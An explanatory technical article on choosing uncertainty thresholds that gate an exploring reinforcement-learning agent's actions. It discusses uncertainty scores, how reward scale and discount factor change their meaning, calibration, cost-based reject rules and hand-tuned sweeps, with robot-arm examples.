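# Setting uncertainty thresholds for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

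## What an uncertainty threshold does while an agent explores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, and the surroundings change to a new state. A reward, a number the designer defines, scores each step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Its value function predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onward if it follows the policy, usually weighting later rewards less than earlier ones.

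In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) taught a robot arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. The state consists of images from two cameras and 19 readings of the arm's pose, speed, grip, force and torque. The action is a movement command, issued ten times a second for up to twelve seconds. While learning, the arm sometimes does damage by pressing too hard or straying over parts of the board it must not touch. A standard learning system with no safety layer caused an average of 56 unsafe events per three-hour training session.

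*SHAPO* (2026) defines safe exploration as collecting informative experience while avoiding catastrophic failures. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that poor performance is tolerable during learning, but safety has to hold in every episode, including the early ones. At that stage, the agent has little data about most of the states it enters, and it can only get that data by entering them. An uncertainty threshold is one way of deciding when it may do so.

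### The gate and the fallback

Write s for the current state, a for the action the policy proposes, and u(s, a) for the uncertainty score, a number the agent computes to say how little it knows about that action in that state. The uncertainty threshold is τ. The gate is then a single rule:

> If u(s, a) ≤ τ, execute a. Otherwise, use the fallback.

The gate runs before every action and need not change how the agent learns. In the USB system, it changes only which action the arm carries out, and the arm still records the result and learns from it. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) describes an early version for imitation learning, where a "novice" network learns to copy an expert. The novice acts only if the variance of its proposed action is below one cut-off and the action's distance from the expert's is below another. Practical gates often have more settings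 than τ. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020), a program picks video quality during streaming, and the fallback takes over only after several uncertain steps in a row, so that one noisy reading does not trigger it.

The fallback can be a complete controller that is safe but mediocre. Rotman and colleagues used a simple, well-tried rule based on how much video the player has buffered. Wendl and colleagues used a conservative policy learned from old data or in a simulator, and their safety proof assumes that this policy meets the safety limit from the start. A recovery policy only brings the robot back to a safer state and then returns control. Shithil and Liu trained theirs on 200 trajectories in which a person steered the arm away from near-failures. The gate can also hand control from the novice to the expert, or halt the machine.

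Changing τ cannot fix a fallback that does not work. Halting is safe only where standing still is harmless, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the motorway as a counterexample. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports an unreliable recovery policy for Ant, a simulated walking robot. It also cautions that designers test recovery policies on starting states they sample themselves, while the learning policy may drive the robot into worse ones.

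### What the uncertainty scores measure

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself and is irreducible. Lütjens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot among pedestrians. Even with unlimited observations, the robot could not be sure whether a particular pedestrian will turn left or right. A pedestrian riding an unfamiliar vehicle, however, is hard to predict because the training data contained nobody like that. An exploration gate should respond to epistemic uncertainty. If the score also includes aleatoric uncertainty, the gate may stay closed at states that are noisy but familiar, and more data will not open it.

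**Ensemble disagreement** is the spread of the predictions of several separately trained models. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five neural networks that differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. Each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the five noise variances plus the variance among the five means, and only the second term measures disagreement. A variance is in the squared units of whatever the networks predict. Menda and colleagues' networks predict actions, so for a motor-driven pendulum the score is in squared units of torque. Lütjens and colleagues' networks predict the probability of a collision, so their variance has no unit and cannot exceed 0.25. One of Rotman and colleagues' scores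 adds up the distances between predicted values, so it is in units of reward. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compare whole predicted distributions and measure disagreement as an amount of information. They take the entropy of the pooled prediction and subtract the average entropy of the members, which removes the noise that all members agree on.

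**Dropout sampling** gets a spread of predictions from one network by using dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left dropout on after training, ran the same input through the network many times, and measured uncertainty as the variance of the outputs plus a constant for noise in the data. The unit is again the square of the predicted quantity. The two methods are easy to combine. Lütjens and colleagues ran five networks twenty times each, and the hundred predictions took an average of 32 milliseconds per step.

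**Evidential networks** need only one pass. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) had a network output four numbers for each input: a prediction m, a count ν of "virtual observations" that support it, and two numbers k and b that describe the noise. The irreducible variance is b/(k − 1), and dividing it by ν gives the epistemic variance. With b = 2 and k = 3, the noise variance is 1, so four virtual observations give an epistemic variance of 0.25 and a hundred give 0.01. Shithil and Liu apply this to the predicted risk of a safety violation, expressed as log-odds, so their score is in squared log-odds. The virtual observations don't count real events, though. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) call the method a heuristic rather than an exact measurement of uncertainty. Jürgens, Meinert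 and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that such scores are relative. They can rank inputs by familiarity, but their size has no dependable meaning, which is a problem for a gate that compares that size with τ.

**Gaussian-process standard deviation** comes from a statistical model that keeps a probability distribution over functions rather than a single fitted curve. For each input, the model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near observed points and grows away from them. σ has the same unit as the predicted quantity, such as metres for a position. Wendl and colleagues consider a model of the robot's dynamics plausible if it stays within βσ of the mean, where β is the confidence multiplier. Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when there are many inputs and large datasets,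 so Menda and colleagues approximated one with an ensemble.

**Prediction error** can signal novelty. In random network distillation, introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), one network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The score is the squared error between the two outputs, which is low where the agent has often been and higher elsewhere. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error, of which only lack of data is epistemic. The others are randomness in the target, a model too limited for the problem, and training that fails to find the best fit. Their design rules out randomness and model limits, because the target is a fixed network of a kind the second network can match, but it does not rule out poor training. The score's unit is the hardest of all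 to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes the score as an unnormalised distance in a learned space, with no fixed relation to the number of visits, and Burda and colleagues warn that its scale varies between environments and over time.

Burda and colleagues added their score to the agent's reward to attract it to states where the score was high. *EUBRL* (2025) likewise directs its agent toward regions of high epistemic uncertainty. Prediction error has also been used for caution. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) credits Gehring and Precup with using it in 2013 to keep an agent among states its value function already predicted well. Lütjens and colleagues used uncertainty in both ways within one training run. The weight on uncertainty in their cost function rose steadily from −50,000, which favored uncertain actions,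 to +200, which penalized them.

### How an uncertainty threshold differs from a risk limit

An uncertainty threshold limits how unsure an agent may be about an action's outcome, regardless of how much harm it expects, while a risk limit caps the expected harm. If a robot arm has jammed a connector at the same angle fifty times, another attempt has high predicted risk but low uncertainty. A gentle movement through empty air that the arm has never visited has low predicted risk but high uncertainty. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) uses this difference to plan exploration for a humanoid robot, steering it toward states of high uncertainty and keeping it out of states where the model predicts failure with low uncertainty.

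Predicted risk alone is not enough to keep exploration safe, because the prediction can be wrong where data are missing. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car and a world model, a learned simulator that the controller uses to predict the results of its actions. The training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden zones. When the world model simulated the car driving into that zone, the simulated car jumped to a safe spot on the far side, and the predicted danger disappeared.

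Shithil and Liu therefore set two thresholds, and the recovery policy takes over if either score reaches its threshold. For the USB task, the risk threshold is a discounted probability of a future violation of 0.65, and the uncertainty threshold is 0.45 in squared log-odds, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Across their three tasks, using both thresholds produced 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone, so uncertainty alone did slightly worse than risk alone. The reduction relative to risk alone was 53.1% on the USB task but 13.9% on a task of threading a nut onto a peg. The hardware result rests on three training runs.

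An algorithm can also account for uncertainty without setting a threshold on it. Wendl and colleagues give the agent a safety budget d, which limits the expected total cost. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy. If the sum reaches d, it switches to the safe policy. The predicted cost includes a penalty at every step proportional to the uncertainty σ. The penalty weight converts uncertainty into cost, so a very uncertain action can still go ahead if enough of the budget remains.

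### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the gate closes although the agent's own action would have been safe, and a miss occurs when it stays open although that action is unsafe. Suppose the arm proposes 1,000 actions, 950 safe and 50 unsafe, and the designer tightens τ from 0.5 to 0.3. The counts below are invented.

| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Own action safe** | 900, falling to 760 | 50 false alarms, rising to 190 |
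| **Own action unsafe** | 20 misses, falling to 5 | 30, rising to 45 |

The tighter threshold prevents 15 misses and adds 140 false alarms, or about nine needless interruptions for each additional unsafe action stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a broken connector is compared with an interruption, so Rotman and colleagues let the operator choose the setting based on their preferred balance between performance and risk. During exploration, a false alarm also deprives the agent of data it would have gained from the action, which might have lowered its uncertainty the next time. Shithil and Liu similarly warn that too many false alarms suppress useful exploration.

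Changing τ only trades missed dangerous actions against false alarms. Reducing both at once requires a better uncertainty score, and no threshold will catch a dangerous action the agent knows thoroughly unless it is tight enough to block almost every action. The balance between the two errors can also shift while τ stays fixed. On the USB task under familiar conditions, Shithil and Liu's system missed 18% of unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 14% of safe ones. With stray objects on the table and the cables laid differently, misses rose to 43% and false alarms fell to 9%, much as they would with a looser threshold.

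### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibrated" has two meanings in this literature. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define it by the gap between a model's forecasts and long-run frequencies. When a calibrated model predicts a 20% chance of a violation, a violation occurs about a fifth of the time. Wendl and colleagues use a stricter requirement. They call a model "well-calibrated" if, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within βσ of the model's mean at every state and action at once.

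Calibrating a threshold means choosing τ so that the gate errs at the intended rate. Seo and colleagues do this by setting τ so that at least a chosen share of familiar transitions falls below it. Rotman and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean adjusting thresholds until different gates deliver the same streaming quality.

Neither kind of calibration implies the other. If a score is pure random noise and τ is set at the value that 95% of safe actions stay under, the false-alarm rate is the intended 5%, but the gate also misses 95% of unsafe actions. Conversely, a model that predicts a 5% chance of violation for every action is perfectly calibrated if 5% of actions do end in one. A gate on that prediction either allows every action or blocks every action, so no threshold can give it a false-alarm rate or miss rate between 0% and 100%.

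On the USB task, Shithil and Liu found that the ensemble ranked cases much better than dropout did but was less well calibrated. The ensemble had a 0.88 chance of ordering a random pair correctly, against 0.68 for dropout, but its stated confidence differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.38, against 0.29. A designer who sets τ by looking at recorded scores can tolerate the poor calibration, because only the ranking affects which trade-offs between false alarms and misses are available. Calibration does matter if the designer reads the score as a literal probability and sets τ to 0.5.

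## Why the same number means different things in different tasks

Setting τ to 0.5 creates a different rule for each score the gate might use. Lütjens and colleagues use a variance that cannot exceed 0.25, so the gate would never close. Menda and colleagues' score is in squared units of torque, so 0.5 is lax for a small motor and strict for a powerful one. If the score comes from value estimates, the meaning of 0.5 also depends on the size of the rewards, how far ahead the agent looks and how many networks make the estimate, all of which a designer can change without changing how dangerous any action is.

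### Reward scale

The return, which the value function predicts, is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards that follow a state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. If the designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant k, every return grows by the factor k, and a network that used to estimate a value Q will estimate kQ if it learns the new returns equally well. The best action in each state stays the same. The standard deviation of several networks' estimates grows by the factor k, and their variance by its square:

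> Var(kQ) = k² Var(Q)

Suppose five networks estimate the value of an action at 9.2, 9.8, 10.0, 10.4 and 10.6. Their mean is 10.0, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.24. This is below the threshold τ = 0.5, so the agent may act. The table shows what happens if the designer changes only the size of the rewards.

| Rewards | Estimates | Standard deviation | Variance | Gate at τ = 0.5 | τ with the same effect as 0.5 originally |
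|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times smaller | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.049 | 0.0024 | Open | 0.005 |
| Original | 9.2 to 10.6 | 0.49 | 0.24 | Open | 0.5 |
| Ten times larger | 92 to 106 | 4.9 | 24 | Closed | 50 |

The gate opens only if the standard deviation is at most 0.71. With the larger rewards, values are about 100, and estimates from networks that are still learning will rarely be that close together, so in practice the gate never opens. With the smaller rewards, values are only about 1, so in practice the standard deviation never exceeds 0.71 and the gate stays open.

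Using the standard deviation as the score reduces the effect from k² to k. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes the effect, so the result is 4.9% in all three rows. But if the designer adds a constant to every reward, the mean value may land near zero, which makes the ratio very large.

Adding a constant to every reward can also change the spread of the networks' value estimates. In a task that never ends, the constant shifts all values equally. In a task with episodes, the shift depends on how many steps remain, so networks that disagree about the length of the episode also disagree about its value. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Return-based Scaling* that having to learn this shift can dominate value learning if the constant is large enough.

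Differences in reward scale are often much larger than a factor of ten. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) compares two Atari video games from a standard set of test games. Rewards in Pong are −1 or +1, while eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. If networks made the same proportional errors on rewards of 1 and 1,600, their variances would differ by a factor of 1,600², or 2.56 million. Schaul and colleagues measured the squared prediction error, which has the same unit as a variance of values, on 57 Atari games. The average error was below 0.01 on a handful of games and above 10,000 on another handful.

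### The discount factor

Suppose a network overestimates every future reward by the same amount e. Its value estimate is then too high by e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), which is 10e at γ = 0.9 and 100e at γ = 0.99. If the constant errors of an ensemble's members have a standard deviation of 0.05, the variance of their value estimates is 0.25 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99. A gate with a variance threshold of 0.5 is open in one case and closed in the other, although the networks predict rewards equally accurately in both.

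This is the worst case, because the errors all have the same sign. If they are independent from step to step, they partly cancel, and the variance is e²/(1 − γ²), where e is now the standard deviation of one step's error. With e = 0.05 again, the variance is 0.013 at γ = 0.9 and 0.126 at γ = 0.99, so the gate is open in both cases. Short episodes also limit how much error accumulates. The USB arm takes at most 120 actions per attempt, and over 120 steps a constant error adds up to 70e at γ = 0.99 instead of 100e.

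Schaul and colleagues reject dividing returns by the horizon 1/(1 − γ) because the largest possible error grows with the horizon, but the typical error is often much smaller. They trained one network to predict values for five discount factors from 0 to 1, and its losses typically differed by a factor of about 100 across them. The loss measures the network's prediction errors rather than disagreement between networks, so this factor does not carry over directly to a gate. The result still shows that no simple function of γ will convert a threshold from one discount factor to another.

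The control rate matters for the same reason. At ten actions a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about ten seconds. Doubling the rate without changing γ shortens the horizon to five seconds. Raising γ to 0.995 restores it, but the agent now adds up twice as many rewards, each about half the size. The value error stays the same only if the error per step also halves.

### The estimator

Scores that avoid rewards altogether have scale problems of their own. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared scores from ensembles that predict a robot's next state. One of these scores is the largest distance between any two members' predictions. The distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps over all state variables. If two members differ by 0.1 on each of d variables, the distance is 0.1√d:

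- 0.2 for 4 variables
- 0.44 for 19, the number of sensor readings from the USB arm
- 1.0 for 100

A gate at 0.5 would therefore close when there are more than 25 variables, even though the members agree equally well on each one. If the variables have different units, the distance also adds metres to newtons, and the variable with the largest numbers dominates the result.

The largest gap also grows with the size of the ensemble, because each extra member is another chance of an extreme prediction. If the members' predictions of a single quantity follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 1.13 with two members, 2.33 with five and 3.08 with ten. Lu and colleagues found the same tendency in trained networks, where scores based on a maximum shifted as they added models, while the ensemble's standard deviation and variance were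 far more stable. The variance still depends somewhat on ensemble size if the program divides by the number of members N, because the result is then on average (N − 1)/N of the true variance, which is 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten.

The same number can mean different things even within a single task. Shithil and Liu's threshold of 0.45 in squared log-odds corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.67 in log-odds. One standard deviation either way covers 34% to 66% around a predicted risk of 50%, but only 0.5% to 1.9% around a predicted risk of 1%. The gate treats the two predictions as equally uncertain, although the first range is more than twenty times as wide.

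Scores also shrink as training proceeds. Some of this is intended, since it lets the agent do more on its own. But scores can also be low at the very start, when the agent has learned nothing. Schaul and colleagues put the typical noise in a value network's output before training at about 0.01. The variance across five such networks would be about 0.0001, so a gate at 0.5 would let the agent act freely. Disagreement appears only after the networks begin to learn from rewards.

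İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, ran into these problems with a game-playing agent that can ask a teacher for a limited number of actions. They argue that hand-set thresholds are sensitive to the model's learning state and to the task, so a designer needs trial runs on the task the agent is supposed to learn. Their program instead computes a new threshold each time it retrains the network that produces the score.

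Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that the best setting can vary widely even when the type of score stays the same. In the algorithms they studied, the agent loses reward equal to its uncertainty multiplied by a weight. The weight determines how heavily uncertainty is penalized, much as a threshold determines how much uncertainty is too much. They used an automatic search to find the best settings on twelve datasets from three simulated robots. On six of the datasets, the search chose the ensemble's standard deviation as the score, and the best weight for that score ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. The search also changed the number of models and the length of the simulated trajectories, so the score's scale does not explain all of this range.

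### What clipping and normalisation repair

Clipping the rewards is the crudest way to put tasks on one scale. DQN, an influential Atari-playing program from 2015, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to +1 so that the same settings would work on many games. Van Hasselt and colleagues object that this changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost and a pellet become worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer ghosts. Clipping is a more serious problem for a gate. If the penalty is 1,000 for breaking a connector and 1 for wasting a second, clipping makes both penalties 1. Networks that disagree about whether the connector will break then differ by at most one unit of reward, so the gate may stay open.

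Clipping also doesn't remove the effect of the discount factor. With rewards between −1 and +1 and γ = 0.99, values can still range from −100 to +100. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the gradients, which are the corrections that training applies to a network. Their size depends strongly on the scale of the values. Across 95% of the Atari games, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it.

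Their alternative, PopArt, reduced the range to less than two orders of magnitude. It normalises the targets, the numbers the value network learns to predict, instead of the rewards. The program keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ of the targets, and the network learns the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ. To recover a value in the original units, the program computes

> f = σg + μ

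where g is the network's output. Changing μ and σ would normally change every value f at once, including those that were already correct. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights of the network's last layer at the same moment. If μ = 8, σ = 2 and g = 1, the value is 10. If new data change μ to 5 and σ to 10, the adjustment changes g to 0.5, and the value is still 10.

A gate benefits from PopArt only if it computes the score from the normalised outputs g, because PopArt is designed to keep the recovered values f in their original units. If the running standard deviation is 2, the five estimates from earlier have a normalised variance of 0.24/4 = 0.06. With rewards ten times larger, the variance is 24 and the running standard deviation is 20, so the normalised variance is still 24/400 = 0.06. The members of an ensemble must also share one μ and one σ for their normalised outputs to be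 comparable.

On the normalised scale, τ = 0.5 permits an action if the networks' estimates vary by no more than 0.71 of the standard deviation of the targets, σ, whatever the units of reward. But the threshold still measures disagreement relative to reward. If all states in a task have nearly the same value, σ is small and the gate blocks actions over trivial disagreements. A few enormous rewards make σ large, so the gate permits actions despite disagreements that could matter for safety.

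The running statistics also drift, and an accident can make the gate far more permissive. Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 1, each new target has a weight of 0.001 in the running statistics, and an accident then produces a target of −1,000. This target raises σ to about 32. The networks' disagreement elsewhere has not changed, but the normalised variance is now a thousand times smaller, so a gate at 0.5 admits actions whose variance would have been close to 500 on the old scale. If all later targets are ordinary, σ² takes about 6,900 updates to fall back to 2.

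Schaul and colleagues saw a comparable disturbance in training. In the game Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's scale jumped sharply, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Updating the statistics more slowly reduces such jumps but delays adaptation. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) gives each update a weight of only 0.0003. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports much worse results with PopArt than with its own method, and suggests that the statistics may not have caught up with the high rewards present in the data from the start of training.

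Schaul and colleagues instead use statistics of all the data the agent has ever seen. They divide each prediction error by a scale σ, where

> σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

The squared scale, σ², is the variance of the rewards plus the variance of the discount factor times the average squared return. The discount factor has a variance because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. For long episodes with γ close to 1, this variance is roughly one divided by the episode's length. With a reward variance of 1, an average squared return of 400 and episodes of 100 steps, σ² is about 1 + 400/100 = 5. Rewards ten times larger make σ ten times larger. The scale stayed steady on Asterix, and across the 57 games it brought losses into a narrower band than clipping or PopArt did. The scale was derived from one-step prediction errors, though. A gate that divides the disagreement of value networks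 by it would remove the reward units and keep much of the discount effect.

Dividing by the agent's own recent errors magnifies the remaining error as predictions improve, because the divisor shrinks. In a small regression experiment, Schaul and colleagues found that this repeatedly made the error jump a thousandfold, so the network never settled. Similarly, if a gate divided disagreement by its recent average, the average score would stay near 1 however much the agent had learned, and the gate would keep interrupting it. Percentile thresholds, which a later section examines, are unaffected by a change of units but have the same problem if they are computed from recent scores.

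### When the score is a probability of harm

A probability has no unit, so multiplying the rewards by a constant does not change it. If the gate's score is the true probability p that an action will cause an accident, a threshold of τ = 0.5 means the same thing in every task, although it is usually the wrong threshold to use.

Suppose the fallback is a request for help that costs c and always prevents the accident, which would cost C. Acting has an expected cost of pC, and asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask whenever

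> p > c/C

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if an accident is exactly twice as bad as a request. If it is a hundred times as bad, the best threshold is 0.01. An agent with τ = 0.5 would then take an action with a 30% chance of an accident, which is as bad in expectation as 30 requests, instead of making one request.

In the previous section's invented counts, the tighter threshold stopped 15 more unsafe actions but led to 155 more requests, including false alarms. If every miss leads to an accident, the change is worthwhile as long as an accident is more than about ten times as bad as a request.

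This rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned a weight to each outcome and minimised the expected loss. Highleyman (1962) set out the simple case in which a correct answer has zero loss and a rejection has a smaller loss than an error. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, related the error rate to the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the general rule, which is to abstain when even the best available answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining.

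*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of c. The classifier rejects an input if the probability of the first class is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. With c = 0.5, it would practically never reject, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time. A gate on actions, however, can only execute or withhold the one action the agent proposes. If that action has a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, a classifier can confidently answer "unsafe", but the agent still needs the fallback.

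A successful action usually also brings some gain, which raises the threshold. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, considers an agent that can act or pass a task on. If it acts, it gains g when it is competent and loses L when the task is one it will fail disastrously. If it passes the task on, it loses c either way. The two options have equal expected results when the probability of disastrous failure is (g + c)/(g + L), so this is the threshold. With g = 1, c = 1 and L = 100, it is about 0.02, twice the value without the gain. Qian calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes rise.

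During exploration, the cost of asking should also include the value of the data the agent loses by not acting. If that data is worth four times the cost of a request, the total cost rises from 1 to 5, and with C = 100 the threshold is 0.05. The data is usually worth most early in training, which is a reason to set a higher threshold then, but that is also when a learned estimate of p is least reliable. The threshold also rises if the fallback sometimes fails. If an accident still happens after 2% of requests, asking is worthwhile only when p is above c/C + 0.02.

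The costs can vary by state. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection cost in Chow's rule depend on the input, so the cut-off also depends on the input. For the USB arm, the cost of a request might be higher at night, when nobody is near the bench, and the cost of an accident might be higher next to a fragile part. If the designer cannot assign a cost to requests but can limit how often the agent makes them, a rule of the same kind is still optimal. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the classifier should then abstain on the most ambiguous cases, up to the permitted rate.

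The probability and the request also have to cover the same period. An arm that takes 120 actions, each with a 1% chance of an accident, has a 70% chance of at least one accident. If each request covers a single action, 0.01 is the right threshold at a cost ratio of 1 to 100. If one request brings a person who steers the whole attempt, the designer should compare c/C with the risk of the whole attempt, which puts the threshold per action close to 0.0001. A discounted probability, such as the one Shithil and Liu predict, matches neither case. With γ = 0.99, an accident that is certain to happen 100 steps from now has a discounted probability of only 0.37.

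In practice the agent has only an estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Small thresholds are especially vulnerable to these errors. If the network predicts 0.005 when the true risk is 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 still allows the action, and each such action has an expected cost of five requests at a cost ratio of 1 to 100. The USB ensemble's stated confidence was off by 0.38 on average, nearly forty times the threshold of 0.01 that a designer would set by applying c/C to its predictions.

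## The case for tuning the threshold by hand for each task

If a threshold means something different in every task, a designer can choose a new one for each task. Designers usually do this with a sweep, trying a range of values on the task itself and keeping the one that works best. The chosen value already accounts for the size of the rewards, the discount factor and the number of networks, provided these stay the same afterwards. The score also doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, as long as it usually ranks unsafe actions above safe ones.

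Hand tuning produces a number that anyone can read and that an engineer can lower after an accident. Applying it takes one comparison per step. It also stays at the value the designer chose, unlike a scale computed from running statistics. The case for hand tuning also depends on the claims that small errors in the threshold do little harm and that trial runs reveal large ones.

### How a sweep works

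For their sweep, Shithil and Liu set aside recordings of 50 successful and 50 failed attempts at each of their three tasks. In simulation, a program detected failures from the exact positions of the objects. On the real arm, a person marked the moment when each failed attempt first went wrong. They tried pairs of thresholds, one for predicted risk and one for uncertainty, and chose the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions. They excluded pairs that would accept or reject nearly everything, and kept the chosen pair fixed during learning. Such a sweep needs little computing because it can reuse the same 100 attempts to test any number of pairs.

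The gates with tuned thresholds reduced the average number of unsafe events per training run on all three tasks:

| Task | No gate | Risk threshold only | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the middle block from a stack (simulated) | 270 | 234 | 154 |
| Threading a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 450 | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB connector (real arm) | 56 | 32 | 15 |

Across the tasks, there were 776 unsafe events in total without a gate, 626 with the risk threshold alone, and 479 with both the risk and uncertainty thresholds. The percentages that Shithil and Liu report imply about 695 with the uncertainty threshold alone. The uncertainty threshold therefore prevented only about a tenth of the unsafe events by itself, but it prevented more when added to the risk threshold.

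A sweep can also repeat the whole learning process with each candidate value. Menda and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Their gate sets separate limits on the variance of the novice's action and on its distance from the expert's action, and they call these two thresholds "easy to interpret". They argue that the permitted distance would ideally shrink smoothly as the variance grows, but they chose two numbers because somebody would otherwise have to tune the shape of a curve. They tested five variance thresholds from 0.02 to 0.5, five distance limits from 0.2 to 5, and five combinations of the two, and measured each setting 100 times.

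No setting was best for both the novice's progress and the joint score of novice and expert during training. The researchers used the joint score as a stand-in for safety because they had no strict definition of failure for this robot. The novice learned more for the same loss of joint score with the variance threshold than with the distance limit.

On a simulated pendulum, where they could define failure, a variance threshold of 0.001 led to no failures in six rounds of training, repeated 30 times. Distance limits of 0.1 and 0.05 both led to some. Thirty repetitions without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10% in any one round. The pendulum's threshold is also 20 to 500 times smaller than the values tested on HalfCheetah, and Menda and colleagues say that they offer no method for choosing either number. (The section on percentiles discusses another hand-set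 value, 0.01 for Atari games.)

Rotman and colleagues had to set more than one number in their video-streaming gates. In the version that uses value estimates, five networks each estimate the value of the current state. The program discards the two estimates furthest from the average and adds up the distances of the other three from their average. It then computes the variance of this sum over the last five steps. The fallback takes over if the variance stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive steps.

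If noise alone pushes the score over the threshold on 5% of steps, and the steps are independent, three in a row will exceed it about once in 8,000 tries. Requiring consecutive steps over the threshold therefore reduces false alarms, but it also delays the fallback. Rotman and colleagues required three consecutive steps in the version that detects unfamiliar network conditions. Each step is a video segment of about four seconds, so the fallback waits for about twelve seconds of video. On the USB arm, three steps would take 0.3 seconds, which may be too long if the arm is already pressing on a connector.

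The window length also needs tuning. Rotman and colleagues used 5 samples with real network recordings and 30 with artificial ones, which varied more. However, *SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a study of laboratory robots, reports that long windows delayed detection and caused more false alarms, while short ones could miss brief but critical periods of uncertainty.

Rotman and colleagues retuned their thresholds for each of six sets of training conditions and describe choosing a threshold as an empirical question. They tested the gates on all 30 combinations in which the test conditions differed from the training conditions. All three gates improved on the ungated program in the worst case, on average and at the median. One gate, based on disagreement between five separately trained agents, still did worse on average than picking the video quality at random. The researchers suspect that the agents had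 learned different good strategies and so disagreed even under familiar conditions. To match the other gates under familiar conditions, this one needed a lax threshold, which caused it to miss unfamiliar conditions.

### How much the exact value matters

Shithil and Liu tested whether their system depends on a precise choice of thresholds by shifting both by 20% and repeating the evaluation. The final success rate changed only slightly, so they conclude that it does not. The last column of the table below shows how far each threshold would move if a designer skipped the sweep and set both to 0.5.

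| Task | Tuned risk threshold | Tuned uncertainty threshold | Change in success after a 20% shift | Shift needed to reach 0.5 (risk, uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.44 | 0.56 | Below 8% | +14%, −11% |
| Nut | 0.61 | 0.64 | Below 9% | −18%, −22% |
| USB | 0.65 | 0.45 | Below 5% | −23%, +11% |

The test doesn't show that 0.5 would have worked as well as the six tuned values, although all of them are fairly close to it. On the nut task, 0.5 is more than 20% away from the tuned uncertainty threshold, and on the USB task it is more than 20% away from the tuned risk threshold. On the block task, 0.5 is within 20% of both tuned thresholds, but using it would loosen the risk threshold and tighten the uncertainty threshold, whereas Shithil and Liu moved both in the same direction.

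The uncertainty thresholds are also close to each other because the system learns the log-odds of a violation from probabilities limited to between 1% and 99%. Unlike most scores, the log-odds therefore stay between −4.6 and +4.6 in every task, whatever the rewards are.

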